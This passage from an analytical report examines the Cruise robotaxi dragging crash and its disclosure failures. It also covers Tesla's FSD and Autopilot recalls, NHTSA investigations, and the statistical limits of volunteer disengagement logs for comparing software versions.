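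The police cited both the Nissan's driver, who fled, and the pedestrian, and concluded that the driver was "most at fault". Quinn Emanuel stressed that the crash would not have happened without the Nissan. This settles much of the argument about blame for the first impacts, but it has no bearing on the fault that led to the recall, because the Cruise car had stopped before it moved again on its own. Robotaxis will continue to encounter crashes that other people cause, and responding safely to them is part of the driving task.

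None of the public documents distinguish the injuries caused by the two impacts from those caused by the dragging. The DMV wrote that the pullover increased the risk of further injury and "may have caused" it. The woman survived and, according to Koopman, reportedly received a settlement of $8 million to $12 million.

### What Cruise left out

For several days, most accounts of the crash outside Cruise left out what happened after the car first stopped. By the morning of October 3, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had then dragged the woman. Cruise representatives met NHTSA and the DMV that day and tried to play the full 45-second video, but internet problems likely kept officials from seeing all of it clearly, and the representatives did not mention the dragging. Cruise showed reporters a shorter video and continued to tell them that the car had come to "a complete stop"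 immediately after the impact. Forbes reported the dragging on October 6, after a San Francisco politician had described it.

Cruise also left the pullover and the dragging out of its first two written reports for the crash database, although NHTSA's order requires companies to describe what happened before, during and after a crash. The third report, in November, included them. A researcher relying on the first two would have read that the robotaxi braked for a person whom another driver had thrown into its path. The researcher would probably have classed the crash as unavoidable, without learning of the fault that led to the recall. NHTSA learned of it within hours because it had asked for the video, which Cruise uploaded that afternoon.

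The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, partly for the omission and partly for the car's behavior. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper on responsibility for AI systems, quotes the order's statement that the car "attempted to perform a pullover maneuver while the pedestrian was underneath". Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise's leaders had set out to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude. In 2024 the California utilities commission fined the company $112,500 and NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty. That November, in an agreement with the Justice Department, Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a month later.

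Cruise hired Quinn Emanuel the day after the suspension, so the detailed record might not exist if Cruise had not been suspended. The record still reflects who paid for it. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, noted that the law firm's clients included Cruise and General Motors, and that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover GM's. Koopman advised readers to assume that both documents present the company in the best possible light.

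The more serious gap for engineers is that both firms excluded Cruise's safety processes from their work. The public therefore knows in great detail what the software did, but not who approved the pullover after side impacts or which tests it had passed. Other companies can apply the lesson about moving after a collision, but they can't learn how Cruise's reviews missed the problem.

### One crash and five million miles

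A single well-documented crash can be enough to establish how a fault works. All the recalled units had the same post-collision logic, so the same inputs would have produced the same pullover in any of them. The DMV reasoned similarly when it also suspended the driverless testing permit. The car in the crash was operating under a different permit, but the department was concerned that the test cars also could not respond safely.

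Engineers can also replay the October 2 log on every later release to check whether the car remains stopped, a more specific test than five million miles of uneventful driving can provide. A pass would not show that the release is safe after other collisions, but a failure would clearly prove a problem.

The investigation could not show how often the fault would cause harm, so Cruise tried to estimate the rate by reviewing its historical driving data and running extensive simulations for about three weeks. It concluded that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The filing does not give the number of simulated crashes, the assumptions behind them or the reason for the tenfold range.

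Even if the estimate is right, the fault mattered more as the fleet grew. Waymo's fleet was covering two million miles a week in the fall of 2025, and at that rate such a collision would happen between once every five weeks and once a year.

Cruise engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until a hotfix was ready. The day after the crash, before anyone had made the estimate, chief executive Kyle Vogt and chief operating officer Gil West decided against it. They cited the overall driving and safety record, and Vogt called the crash an "edge case". The later estimate suggests that a few more weeks of driving carried a small risk, but that record contained almost no evidence about what the cars did after hitting someone. The fleet kept operating until the DMV stopped it in California, and Cruise paused it elsewhere two days later.

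The crash alone gives only a very rough idea of the rate of such collisions. Cruise had driven a little over five million miles, and one event in that distance is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate anywhere between about once in 900,000 miles and once in 200 million. Cruise had about a 40 percent chance of seeing at least one such collision by then if the pessimistic end of its estimate was right, and about a 5 percent chance if the optimistic end was. The crash therefore fits the pessimistic end better but does not rule out the optimistic one.

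Collisions with pedestrians would be a better basis than miles, since the rule applies only after a collision. NHTSA reviewed 2,759 reports that Cruise had identified, of which 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian. Five were collisions with a pedestrian, and three caused an injury. These counts are hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's statement that October 2 was the first pedestrian injury in over five million miles, unless the two sources counted different cars or kinds of injury.

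Cruise's software made the wrong choice after at least one of the five collisions. NHTSA did not publish how the software responded after the other four. If the same rule had applied in all five, the true failure rate per pedestrian collision could be from under 1 percent to about 70 percent.

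## Tesla's driver-assistance recalls and the federal investigations of them

Nobody inside the Cruise car could have stopped it from driving on with a woman underneath, but the driver supervising a customer's Tesla on Full Self-Driving (FSD) can step in. NHTSA therefore learns of FSD's faults mainly from driver complaints, crashes that drivers failed to prevent, and its own test drives.

Tesla first released a beta version of FSD to a small group of customers in October 2020. Its older Autopilot combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with cruise control that adjusts to traffic. Four recalls between 2021 and 2023 concerned these features, and only the first clearly involved a regression.

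| | FSD beta 10.3 (21V-846) | Rolling stops (22V-037) | Traffic-law faults (23V-085) | Autopilot misuse (23V-838) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall decision | October 26, 2021 | January 20, 2022 | February 7, 2023 | December 5, 2023 |
| Cars | 11,728 | 53,822 | 362,758 | 2,031,220 |
| Software covered | One release | Every release with the feature since October 2020 | All FSD beta versions | All Autosteer versions |
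| What led to the recall | Customers' reports | Meetings with NHTSA | NHTSA's own tests | NHTSA's crash investigation |
| Cause given by Tesla | Fault between two chips | Intended behavior | Not reported | Not reported |

### The update of October 23, 2021

Tesla released FSD beta 10.3 late on a Saturday, and by Sunday morning customers were reporting false collision warnings and sudden braking. Some called the update "almost undrivable", according to The Drive's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 12,000 Cars After Faulty FSD Beta Update*.

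Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) attributes the problem to a break in communication between two computer chips. It occurred when a car woke from Sentry Mode, in which a parked Tesla monitors its surroundings, or from a similar standby mode. One of the chips sleeps in these modes. The neural networks that process video on that chip then ran less consistently than they should and sometimes calculated a negative velocity for nearby vehicles.

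Tesla did not define the term, but it presumably means that a vehicle driving ahead appeared to be coming toward the car. For example, a Tesla might be safely following another car at 60 mph, with a constant gap of 150 feet. If the software suddenly misread the other car's speed as minus 10 mph, the two cars would seem to be closing at 70 mph, about a second and a half from a collision. Emergency braking would be the correct response if that reading were true.

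Tesla's engineers reproduced the fault by Sunday evening, found its cause and wrote a correction. They tested it overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning, about a day after the first reports. In the meantime, Tesla canceled the update on cars that had not installed it. On the others, it restored an earlier version or switched off the collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, which left some cars without those protections until they installed the correction. By November 12, every affected car had the correction. Tesla knew of 39 customer reports and no crashes.

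Waymo took 38 days to decide on a hotfix after its first known school bus event. Tesla responded faster largely because drivers readily notice a car that brakes for no reason, and about one car in 300 produced a report within two days. A staged release should catch a fault this common. If Tesla had started with 1,000 cars and their owners had reported at the same rate, the chance of at least one report within two days would have been about 96 percent. Tesla has not explained why its tests missed the fault, but a test drive that began with the car already awake would not have triggered it.

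### Rolling through stop signs

The rolling-stop recall covered software that worked as Tesla had designed it. From October 2020, FSD could pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph without stopping. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists the conditions. The driver had to turn the function on in the settings, and the car had to be approaching the intersection below 5.6 mph in good visibility, with no road into the intersection posted above 30 mph. The software also had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

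Every release would have passed a test against that specification. Tesla knew of no crashes, warranty claims or field reports related to the rolling-stop function in the 15 months before the recall decision, and chief executive Elon Musk wrote that "there were no safety issues", according to Insurance Journal (2022). This record is limited evidence of safety, partly because drivers who had chosen the setting had little reason to complain about it. The function also depended on the software's detection of other road users, so a later release that was worse at detecting cyclists would have made rolling stops more dangerous even if the stopping rule had not changed.

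Tesla decided to disable the function after two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022.

### Four behaviors across all beta versions

A year later, on January 25, 2023, NHTSA asked Tesla for another recall because FSD could break traffic laws in four situations:

- driving through some intersections on a "stale" yellow light, one that has been yellow for a while;
- stopping too briefly at some stop signs, particularly when nobody else was there;
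- adjusting its speed where the limit changes;
- leaving a turn-only lane to continue straight ahead.

NHTSA had found the problem in its own tests, according to Michigan Public (2023). Tesla's records would hardly have revealed it. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) lists only 18 warranty claims that might be related. At least the earliest probably concerned something else, since it dated from May 2019, well over a year before FSD beta reached customers.

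Tesla did not concur with NHTSA's analysis but filed the recall. The recall covered "all versions" of FSD beta up to the one with the remedy, so, as with Waymo's similarly worded recalls, it is not possible to tell from the filing when each behavior began. The remedy was an update to "improve" the four behaviors. Tesla set no target for the amount of improvement, which left NHTSA without a standard for judging later failures.

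### Autopilot and inattentive drivers

The largest recall concerned how Autopilot kept drivers attentive. NHTSA opened its investigation in August 2021, after eleven incidents in which Teslas on Autopilot hit stationary emergency vehicles. The agency reviewed 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) groups the crashes by how they happened. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path, and 14 people died. In 145, the car lost grip, for example on a wet road. In 111, the driver seemed to have accidentally switched off Autosteer, usually by nudging the wheel, while cruise control kept the car moving. Another 75 involved FSD beta, and the remaining 414 were unclear, unrelated, another driver's fault or of some other kind.

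For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible. An attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to react in 59 of them, and more than ten seconds in 19. The drivers in these crashes had nonetheless met Tesla's criteria for engagement, so people who were not watching the road could pass its check. NHTSA called the mismatch between Autopilot's permissive operation and its weak driver engagement a "critical safety gap".

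NHTSA did not break these crashes down by software release. It hardly needed to for this defect, because the weak check persisted across releases, but the counts are much less useful for questions about a particular release. Crashes with FSD beta rose from 15 in the first four and a half years to 60 in the following year, but the number of cars with the feature was also growing steeply.

Tesla again did not concur but agreed to add controls in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023). The update made visual alerts more prominent, made Autosteer simpler to switch on and off, and added checks when drivers use it off the highway. Drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention lose access to Autosteer.

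### Crashes after the Autopilot remedy

Four and a half months later, on April 25, 2024, NHTSA closed the investigation and opened a recall query, as it did for Waymo's school bus remedy in 2026. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes of the same kinds as before and worrying results from preliminary tests of updated cars. Part of the remedy worked only if the owner opted in, and a driver could easily reverse it. NHTSA also questioned why Tesla had sent out further updates that seemed to address the same concerns without making them part of the recall.

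The 20 crashes show that the update did not end the problem, but they are weak evidence that it had no effect. NHTSA counted 216 crashes in these three categories in roughly the last year of its crash review, or about 17 a month. At that rate, about 75 would have happened between the recall and the query. The two counts are not really comparable, however, because Tesla updated some cars later than others, crash reports often arrive late, and NHTSA published no mileage for either period.

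The query still appears to be open after more than two and a half years, against a target of eight months. Owners can get the remedy without visiting a workshop, but some cars still lack it two years on. By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the recalled cars had it and almost 24,000 did not, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

### Glare, fog and dust

FSD relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added software that detects when glare, fog or dust degrades the camera view and warns the driver. NHTSA opened an investigation into FSD in 2.4 million cars on October 17, 2024, after four crashes in such conditions.

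By March 18, 2026, NHTSA had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and upgraded its FSD investigation to an engineering analysis. NHTSA (2026) put the number of affected cars at 3,203,754, and Just Auto reported that the agency was checking six more crashes. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, FSD either gave no warning or gave one only immediately before impact. In several, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

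The fatal crash happened on November 28, 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later, on June 27, 2024, and began developing an update to the detection software the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) notes that when the agency upgraded the case, it still did not know when Tesla had sent out the update or which cars had it. Tesla also told the agency that limits in how it stored and labeled data had prevented a uniform search for such crashes, and NHTSA believes some are missing as a result.

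On July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further questions, with answers due on August 12. Some of them, in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), concern updates that may have reduced safety. In 2024, for example, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asked what studies had supported this change. A driver looking away from the road could miss a silent yellow alert that they would have noticed if it were red and had a chime. If so, the change was a regression in the warning, even if the driving software stayed the same.

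The agency also asked about every update since April 2023 that reduced needless braking in poor visibility, and what Tesla had sacrificed to achieve this. Detection systems commonly face a tradeoff between false alarms and missed warnings. Suppose the software warns the driver whenever it estimates at least a 50 percent chance that the view is degraded. Raising the threshold to 70 percent would remove many false alarms, and drivers would like the new release better, but the software would no longer warn them about a patch of fog it rates at 60 percent. Tesla had good reason to want fewer false alarms after the false braking of 2021, and customer reports would have pushed it in that direction, because a missed warning produces a report only if the driver notices it or crashes.

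NHTSA's request also covers Tesla's public statements, including its claim that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", because a driver who believes this will be less ready to take over.

### Red lights and wrong lanes

A second investigation, into traffic violations, began on October 7, 2025 and covers about 2.9 million cars. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, none fatal, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. Most reports describe cars that ran a red light or moved into oncoming lanes. In at least some of the red-light crashes, the car seems to have stopped properly and then set off while the light was still red.

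Several of the red-light incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to NHTSA that the fault was repeatable. Tesla has since taken action there, but the agency did not describe the change. It could be a general improvement in how FSD reads signals or a correction for that one place, such as a change to map data, which would not help at similar intersections elsewhere.

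NHTSA also listed four crash reports, six complaints and a media report of cars that used the wrong lane at an intersection, some by going straight from a turn-only lane. This closely resembles one of the four behaviors in the February 2023 recall. Tesla's improvement may have been incomplete, or a later release may have undone it. The agency's public summary does not include the software version each car was running or how the car behaved under earlier versions, both of which would be needed to tell these explanations apart.

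On December 3, 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla for the software and map versions in each incident, monthly mileage, and Tesla's view of whether an attentive driver could have intervened in each crash (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025). By then the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports.

Tesla took months to answer NHTSA's questions. In January 2026, it told the agency that a keyword search had left 8,313 records to check by hand, at about 300 a day, and that it could then analyze about ten incidents a week in detail (NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026)). NHTSA moved the deadline for the crash logs and video to March 9. On March 4, it gave Tesla until April 13 to describe its tests and software changes, and noted an agreement to limit these answers to FSD (Supervised), the name that replaced FSD beta. The answers may therefore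 omit the changes Tesla made after the 2023 recall. In a last extension, NHTSA gave Tesla until April 17 to complete its accounts of the crashes.

In June 2026, NHTSA opened a separate investigation after a Model 3 drove into a house and killed a resident. The driver told sheriff's deputies that he had been using driver assistance, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026). In October, the agency was also reviewing a petition about alleged speeding in school zones by Tesla's robotaxi service, which has about 1,000 cars, according to Lambert's *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (2026).

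### The case for fast wireless fixes

Tesla's best argument for fast software updates is how it handled a fault over one weekend in October 2021. A workshop recall of the 11,728 affected cars would have taken months, but Tesla was sending out a tested correction about a day after the first complaint, and owners only had to install it. Fast updates also help when a fault is not fully understood, because the company can switch off a feature first and look for the cause afterwards.

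NHTSA's investigation of Actually Smart Summon, which lets owners move a parked car with a phone app, also ended well for Tesla. The agency closed it in April 2026 after about 100 crashes and no injuries, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). NTD's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla’s Remote-Driving Feature, Citing Low Risk* (2026) notes that Tesla had released six wireless updates. NHTSA based its decision largely on the low speeds and minor damage, so the closure does not prove that the updates fixed the feature. Making six rounds of corrections in little more than a year would probably be impractical with mechanical parts.

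The same channel distributes faults just as fast. In May 2026, Tesla recalled 218,868 cars because the rearview camera image could lag in software version 2026.8.6 (Quartz, 2026). This was not a driver-assistance fault, but the release had reached almost 19 times as many cars as beta 10.3. Fast updates help most with faults that drivers notice at once. They did little for the four traffic-law behaviors, which NHTSA had to point out, or for the visibility crashes, because Tesla began work on an update seven months after the fatal one.

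### What complaints and crash reports miss

Owner complaints give the car's model, the date and a description, but usually not the software version. In one exception, vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11486503* (2022), the owner blamed FSD beta 10.69.2.2 for repeated false braking at 70 to 75 mph. The complaint is a useful lead, but the owner could not know whether the release had caused the problem, and the dealer said the car was performing as designed.

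People also complain more when a fault is in the news. Days after the beta 10.3 recall, a Model 3 owner without FSD told NHTSA that their car had braked for no reason "since day one". The incident they reported happened three weeks before the faulty release, according to vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11439075* (2021). Someone counting false-braking complaints by filing date could have wrongly blamed the October update for it. Other complaints may never have been filed. Carrier Management (2021) reported that in October 2021, NHTSA told Tesla it was concerned about limits on what beta drivers could disclose about safety problems.

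Crash reports also have gaps. Tesla receives automatic data mostly from crashes that set off an air bag, a seat belt tensioner or a similar device, and air bags deploy in only 18 percent of the crashes that police record. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit because Tesla had submitted many reports several months or more after the crashes (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025). According to NHTSA (2025), Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. A late report can make a fault seem to have begun with a software release that came out long after the crash.

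The driver is the largest complication, because crash counts reflect both the software's errors and how often drivers catch them. Suppose one release starts to run a red light once every 20,000 miles, and drivers stop it 99 times out of 100. The car then runs a red light once every two million miles. The next release makes the mistake half as often, but drivers have come to trust it and stop it only 97 times out of 100. The car now runs a red light about once every 1.3 million miles, so the public record gets worse even though the software improved. The reverse can also happen, when a bad release makes drivers nervous and they watch it more closely. Volunteers who log their takeovers for each release record some of the errors that never become crashes, but NHTSA's files mostly don't include them.

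Tesla may already have the comparison between versions that investigators need. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA observed that Tesla's internal documents frequently use "regressions" as a measure of performance. It asked for the definition, any earlier definitions and any comparisons between versions. Tesla's answer is unlikely to become public. In 2025, Tesla requested confidential treatment for its entire reply to one round of questions in the same investigation, so that reply has no public version (NHTSA, *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025*, 2025).

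## Volunteer logs and test drives that compare Tesla Full Self-Driving versions

Several hundred Tesla owners log when they take over from FSD and which software version they were using. Owners often claim that FSD gets better with one version and worse with the next, and these logs are the main public evidence for checking those claims. They show a large improvement between early 2024 and mid-2026. Most of the smaller changes could be due to chance or to differences in who was driving and where.

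In a version name such as v14.3.2, 14 is the generation, 14.3 is a larger update within it and the final 2 is a small revision.

### What the volunteers record

Elias Martinez, one of the first FSD beta testers, runs the FSD Community Tracker, which he developed with a Canadian Tesla driver. Volunteers enter problems on the car's screen as they drive and upload them later. According to Hetzner (2025), in *‘Elon is gambling’*, weekly recognition of top contributors encourages volunteers to log more.

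The FSD Community Tracker defines its terms as follows:

- A disengagement is a takeover in which the driver has to steer, brake or press the accelerator because the car is doing something wrong or unsafe.
- A critical disengagement is one that concerns safety, such as avoiding a crash, a run red light or the wrong side of the road.
- A non-critical disengagement concerns something else, such as a wrong lane, a poor merge or courtesy to other drivers.
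- An intervention is a lighter correction, such as a tap on the accelerator, and does not count as a disengagement.

The best-known score is the number of miles driven per critical disengagement. It doesn't capture much of what owners complain about. For example, a car that hesitates at every crosswalk could still get a perfect score, because the driver only has to tap the accelerator, which doesn't count as a critical disengagement.

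*The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, a mid-2026 post on Dominik Roth's blog, used the tracker's underlying data from 387 testers. Most are experienced, motivated FSD users in North America, and they drive on city streets and highways.

| Version | Miles per critical disengagement | City miles per critical disengagement | Drives with a critical disengagement | Drives with any disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
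| 12.3 | 177 | 121 | 7.8% | 43.0% |
| 12.5 | 273 | 129 | 6.8% | 26.0% |
| 13.2 | 444 | 217 | 3.5% | 19.8% |
| 14.1 | 9,263 | 4,109 | 0.2% | 15.9% |
| 14.2 | 1,642 | 696 | 1.1% | 16.9% |
| 14.3 | 1,750 | 853 | 1.0% | 35.5% |

The percentages leave out testers with fewer than 50 miles. Roth does not list the miles and events behind each version, so event counts have to come from press snapshots of the tracker that mention the mileage.

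### How far chance can move the score

Suppose a version records 30 critical disengagements in 12,000 miles, or one per 400 miles. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true average over that distance is about 20 to 43 events, so the true rate could be anywhere from one per 280 miles to one per 590 miles, approximately.

Suppose volunteers drive 12,000 miles on one version and record 30 events, an average of 400 miles per event. Over the same distance, a later version with 40 events averages 300 miles per event, and one with 24 averages 500. Two identical versions would differ by chance at least as much as 30 and 40 events more than a quarter of the time, and at least as much as 30 and 24 about half the time. Volunteers would need to log about 140,000 miles on each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real improvement from 400 to 500 miles per event. Even this estimate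 is optimistic because it assumes that events are independent. The uncertainty is larger if, for example, one volunteer's commute includes an intersection that FSD gets wrong every morning.

In February 2025, the volunteer tracker had about 15,000 miles on v13 and a score of 489 miles per critical disengagement, according to Electrek's *Elon Musk-approved Tesla Full Self-Driving dataset doubled*. That implies about 31 critical disengagements, few enough that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 340 to 710 miles. The highway score had fallen from 723 to 624 as the mileage nearly doubled, but the earlier score rested on at most 11 events, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

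Other v13 figures differ even for the same release, so the difference doesn't show that the software changed. Hetzner gave about 340 miles for release 13.2.9 in July 2025, while Roth's later extract gives 395.

Tesla promised that v13 would go five to six times as far as v12.5 between necessary interventions. Electrek calculated a 2.7-fold gain, using an average of 183 miles for v12.5, but the table implies only 1.6-fold. In January 2025, Musk used a more flattering comparison, praising a jump in highway miles from 85 to 724 as "exponential improvement". Hetzner (2025) pointed out in *Elon Musk praises the ‘exponential improvement’ he’s seeing in Tesla’s full self-driving* that the older figure included v12.5 builds from before Tesla moved highway driving to a single neural network in September 2024. The improvement is much more gradual when only the later builds are counted.

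### The v14.1 spike

The largest swing in the table is the rise to 9,263 miles per critical takeover with v14.1 and the fall to 1,642 with v14.2. Volunteers logged critical takeovers more than five times as often per mile with v14.2 as with v14.1, so the earlier version's record was a poor guide to the later one's.

Roth's blog concludes that the fall was an artifact of thin early data, but its arguments are weaker than they look. One is that the share of drives without a critical disengagement barely moved, from 99.8 to 98.9 percent. That means the share with one rose from 0.2 to 1.1 percent, the same fivefold change as in miles between critical disengagements.

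Roth also found that excluding testers with fewer than 50 miles changed no version's share of drives with a critical disengagement by more than half a percentage point, and inferred that newcomers made no difference. But including those testers triples the share for v14.1, from 0.2 to 0.6 percent, and leaves the share for v14.2 unchanged. This shrinks the gap between the two versions from fivefold to less than twofold.

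The v14.1 data were probably not thin. In October 2025, Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14 disappoints with hallucinations, brake stabbing, and speeding* reported a score of 732 miles per critical disengagement on just over 4,000 miles of v14 driving, which implies about six critical disengagements. Unless the tracker later counted those events differently, volunteers must have logged at least 55,000 miles on v14.1 for the score to reach 9,263, nearly all of them without another critical disengagement. Roth's text calls the 95 percent range extremely wide, but the code gives 9,138 to 9,388 miles. Sampling error would be that small only after about 21,000 critical disengagements, so the published range is not a usable measure of chance.

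A change in drivers is the most likely explanation for much of the fall. Tesla gave v14.1 only to early-access users, while v14.2 came with a 30-day free trial for about 1.5 million cars. New users can easily drive more than 50 miles and still be nervous, so Roth's filter would not have removed the effect. A real regression remains possible. Comparing drivers who used both v14.1 and v14.2 would test for one, but Roth's analysis does not do this.

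### The v14.3 dip

The share of drives with any disengagement rose from 16.9 to 35.5 percent in v14.3, while the share with a critical disengagement hardly changed. Drivers took over much more often for things they did not consider dangerous.

Roth traces the dip to v14.3.2 and blames Tesla's rewrite of its compiler, the program that turns the neural network into instructions for the car's chip. But the headline of S&P Global's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite* indicates that the rewrite arrived with v14.3, so the rewrite does not explain why v14.3.2 in particular was worse.

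Two changes to the cars' displays may have exaggerated the swing. According to Roth, v14.3.2 added a structured way for drivers to record why they had disengaged, which could have prompted volunteers to log more takeovers. The score recovered with the next release, v14.3.3. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v14.3.3 (2026.14.6.6) adds a new FSD intervention-free live streak counter* describes a display in that release that shows drivers how many miles the car has driven since their last intervention. The counter gives drivers on a long streak a reason not to intervene over a clumsy lane change.

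Still, some of the dip was probably real. Owners complained that some v14.3 builds braked suddenly for no reason, made wrong turns and hesitated at crosswalks. Tesla Oracle's *FSD v14.3.1 (2026.2.9.7)* had already collected reports of situations that FSD used to handle better, although other owners saw improvements.

### Braking, lanes and railroad crossings

Braking shows the clearest pattern of improving and then worsening between versions. Electrek described "brake stabbing" in v14.1.4, in which the car repeatedly hit and released the brakes, as well as needless stops at the roadside. The car sometimes seemed to mistake another vehicle's turn signal for emergency lights. The later v14.2.2.2 hesitated less in traffic and handled lanes better, according to Tesletter's *Issue 392*. Complaints about braking returned with v14.3. These accounts fit a regression, but nobody has published how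 often each version braked without cause.

Other faults look more like old weaknesses that Tesla has not fixed. Martinez said in July 2025 that FSD was still running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road, and NHTSA began investigating such violations that October. Lane and navigation problems were still the two main types of failure in the v14 logs.

Railroad crossings have also remained a problem. In July 2025, a Tesla robotaxi in Austin tried to cross the tracks as a train approached, and the safety observer had to stop the car. Thirteen months later, a driver using v14.3.7 reported that the car had failed to stop at an active crossing and nearly driven into a train (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*). Two incidents are too few to show whether the rate has changed, but they show that v14 had not removed the danger.

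Tesla has held back or quickly replaced some releases. According to Electrek, it ran into problems in testing v12.4 and never released it widely, even though Musk had predicted a five- to tenfold gain in miles between interventions. Tesla withdrew beta 10.3 in 2021, but since v12.4 it has more often sent out a revision than withdrawn a release. By October 24, 2026, it had reached v14.3.13, which had the same release notes as the version before (24/7 Wall St.'s *Tesla FSD V14.3.13 rolls out with unchanged release notes* (2026)).

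Replacing a bad release quickly limits the harm but also makes the problem harder to detect. At one critical disengagement per 1,700 miles, volunteers would expect about six in 10,000 logged miles. If a revision doubled that rate, they would expect about 12, and Tesla might replace the release before anyone could tell whether the increase was due to chance.

### Older and newer cars

Tesla has sold cars with two generations of driving computer during this period, HW3 and HW4. At release, v13 ran only on HW4, so HW3 cars stayed on older software until they received a reduced version called v14 Lite. Because the two groups run different software, a difference between their scores would not isolate the effect of the computer.

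In August 2026, an owner said that a car running v14.1 Lite had driven over a log at 32 mph without stopping (Lambert 2026, *Watch Tesla FSD v14 Lite drive over a giant log without stopping*). This is weak evidence about v14 on newer cars, because the Lite version is different software despite the similar name.

A chart that pools both kinds of car can rise or fall when the mix changes, which may have happened in the tracker's monthly figures. The share of drives with a critical disengagement rose from 5.1 percent in June 2025 to 11.4 percent in August, then fell to 5.0 percent in September. Tesla released no major FSD version to customers in those months. More logs from HW3 cars, a few new testers or harder summer trips could each have caused the rise.

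### Biases that more miles do not remove

Logging more miles reduces the random error in a comparison of two scores, but it doesn't correct for differences in the drivers, roads or habits that produced them.

The average miles per critical disengagement depends heavily on which roads volunteers drive. In Roth's state figures, they drove about 2,520 miles per critical disengagement in Texas, 345 in California and 80 in Oregon. If volunteers logged 80 percent of their miles in Texas and 20 percent in California on one release, then split their miles equally between the two states on the next, the average would fall from about 1,100 miles to about 600, even if the software and the state rates stayed the same. Volunteers also repeat favorite routes, so a fix at one intersection can improve the average more than it improves driving elsewhere.

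Volunteers use their own judgment when they decide whether to take over and how to label the takeover. If FSD drifts toward a parked truck, one volunteer might call the takeover critical, and another might call it a lane problem. A third might wait and find that the car corrects itself. Even if each driver were consistent, the software would appear to get worse if more cautious drivers joined the group.

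Drivers' trust also changes with the version. The Electrek writer who had tested every release of Autopilot and FSD was growing complacent with v14, which often took him hundreds of miles without a takeover (Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14 is so good it’s making me dangerously complacent*). A driver who stops watching closely will miss some errors that happen to cause no harm, so the log will omit them. Tesla also made the driver-monitoring reminders less insistent in v14.2.2.2, which could have had the same effect.

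Comparing the same people on both versions removes some of these problems. Roth found 17 testers with usable scores on both v13 and v14. Their share of drives without a critical disengagement rose by 1.6 percentage points on average, and 12 of the 17 improved or held steady. The comparison probably understates the gain, because the data have no score for a tester who never had a critical disengagement on a version. This excludes 76 percent of the v14 records, which come from the drivers for whom v14 worked best.

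### Test drives

Owners' long trips attract attention because they appear to be direct evidence of reliability. David Moss, a lidar salesman from Washington, drove a Model 3 for 20,000 miles without intervening, according to *This Tesla Drove Itself For 20K Miles With Zero Human Intervention Involved* (Richman, 2026). Tesletter reported that a site called FSD Database had verified an owner's trip of more than 10,000 miles through 24 states on v14.2.

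At v14's mid-2026 average of 1,950 miles per critical disengagement, a typical driver would have about a 1 in 28,000 chance of covering 20,000 miles without one. Moss was probably not typical, because he is known for long-distance trips, which tend to include a lot of highway, and a driver protecting a record may tolerate more before taking over. Thousands of other owners may also have started streaks that ended early and went unreported.

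Short drives can provide useful observations about single encounters, but little evidence about rare failures. The blogger Sawyer Merritt drove v15 for about 25 minutes in November 2026 and found it more cautious around pedestrians than v14. In a parking lot, the car braked for someone running across its path before he noticed the person (Nedelea, in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*).

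A test that could compare two versions would send matching cars over the same routes at the same times of day, one running each release. Observers would not know which release they were riding in and would use written rules to decide which events count as critical.

Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier supporting its request for European approval of FSD, reports more than 230,000 tests on fixed routes in six European cities. Each test is one encounter with a chosen feature, such as a traffic light or a crosswalk. Tesla reports that FSD passed more than 99 percent of the tests with no safety-critical events, and it breaks the results down by weather and time of day. The weakest category in the summary was roundabouts, with a 98.9 percent pass rate over 6,974 tests, or about 77 failures. Repeating the routes on every release would be a good way to find regressions, but the summary does not compare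 releases.

### Tesla's own figures

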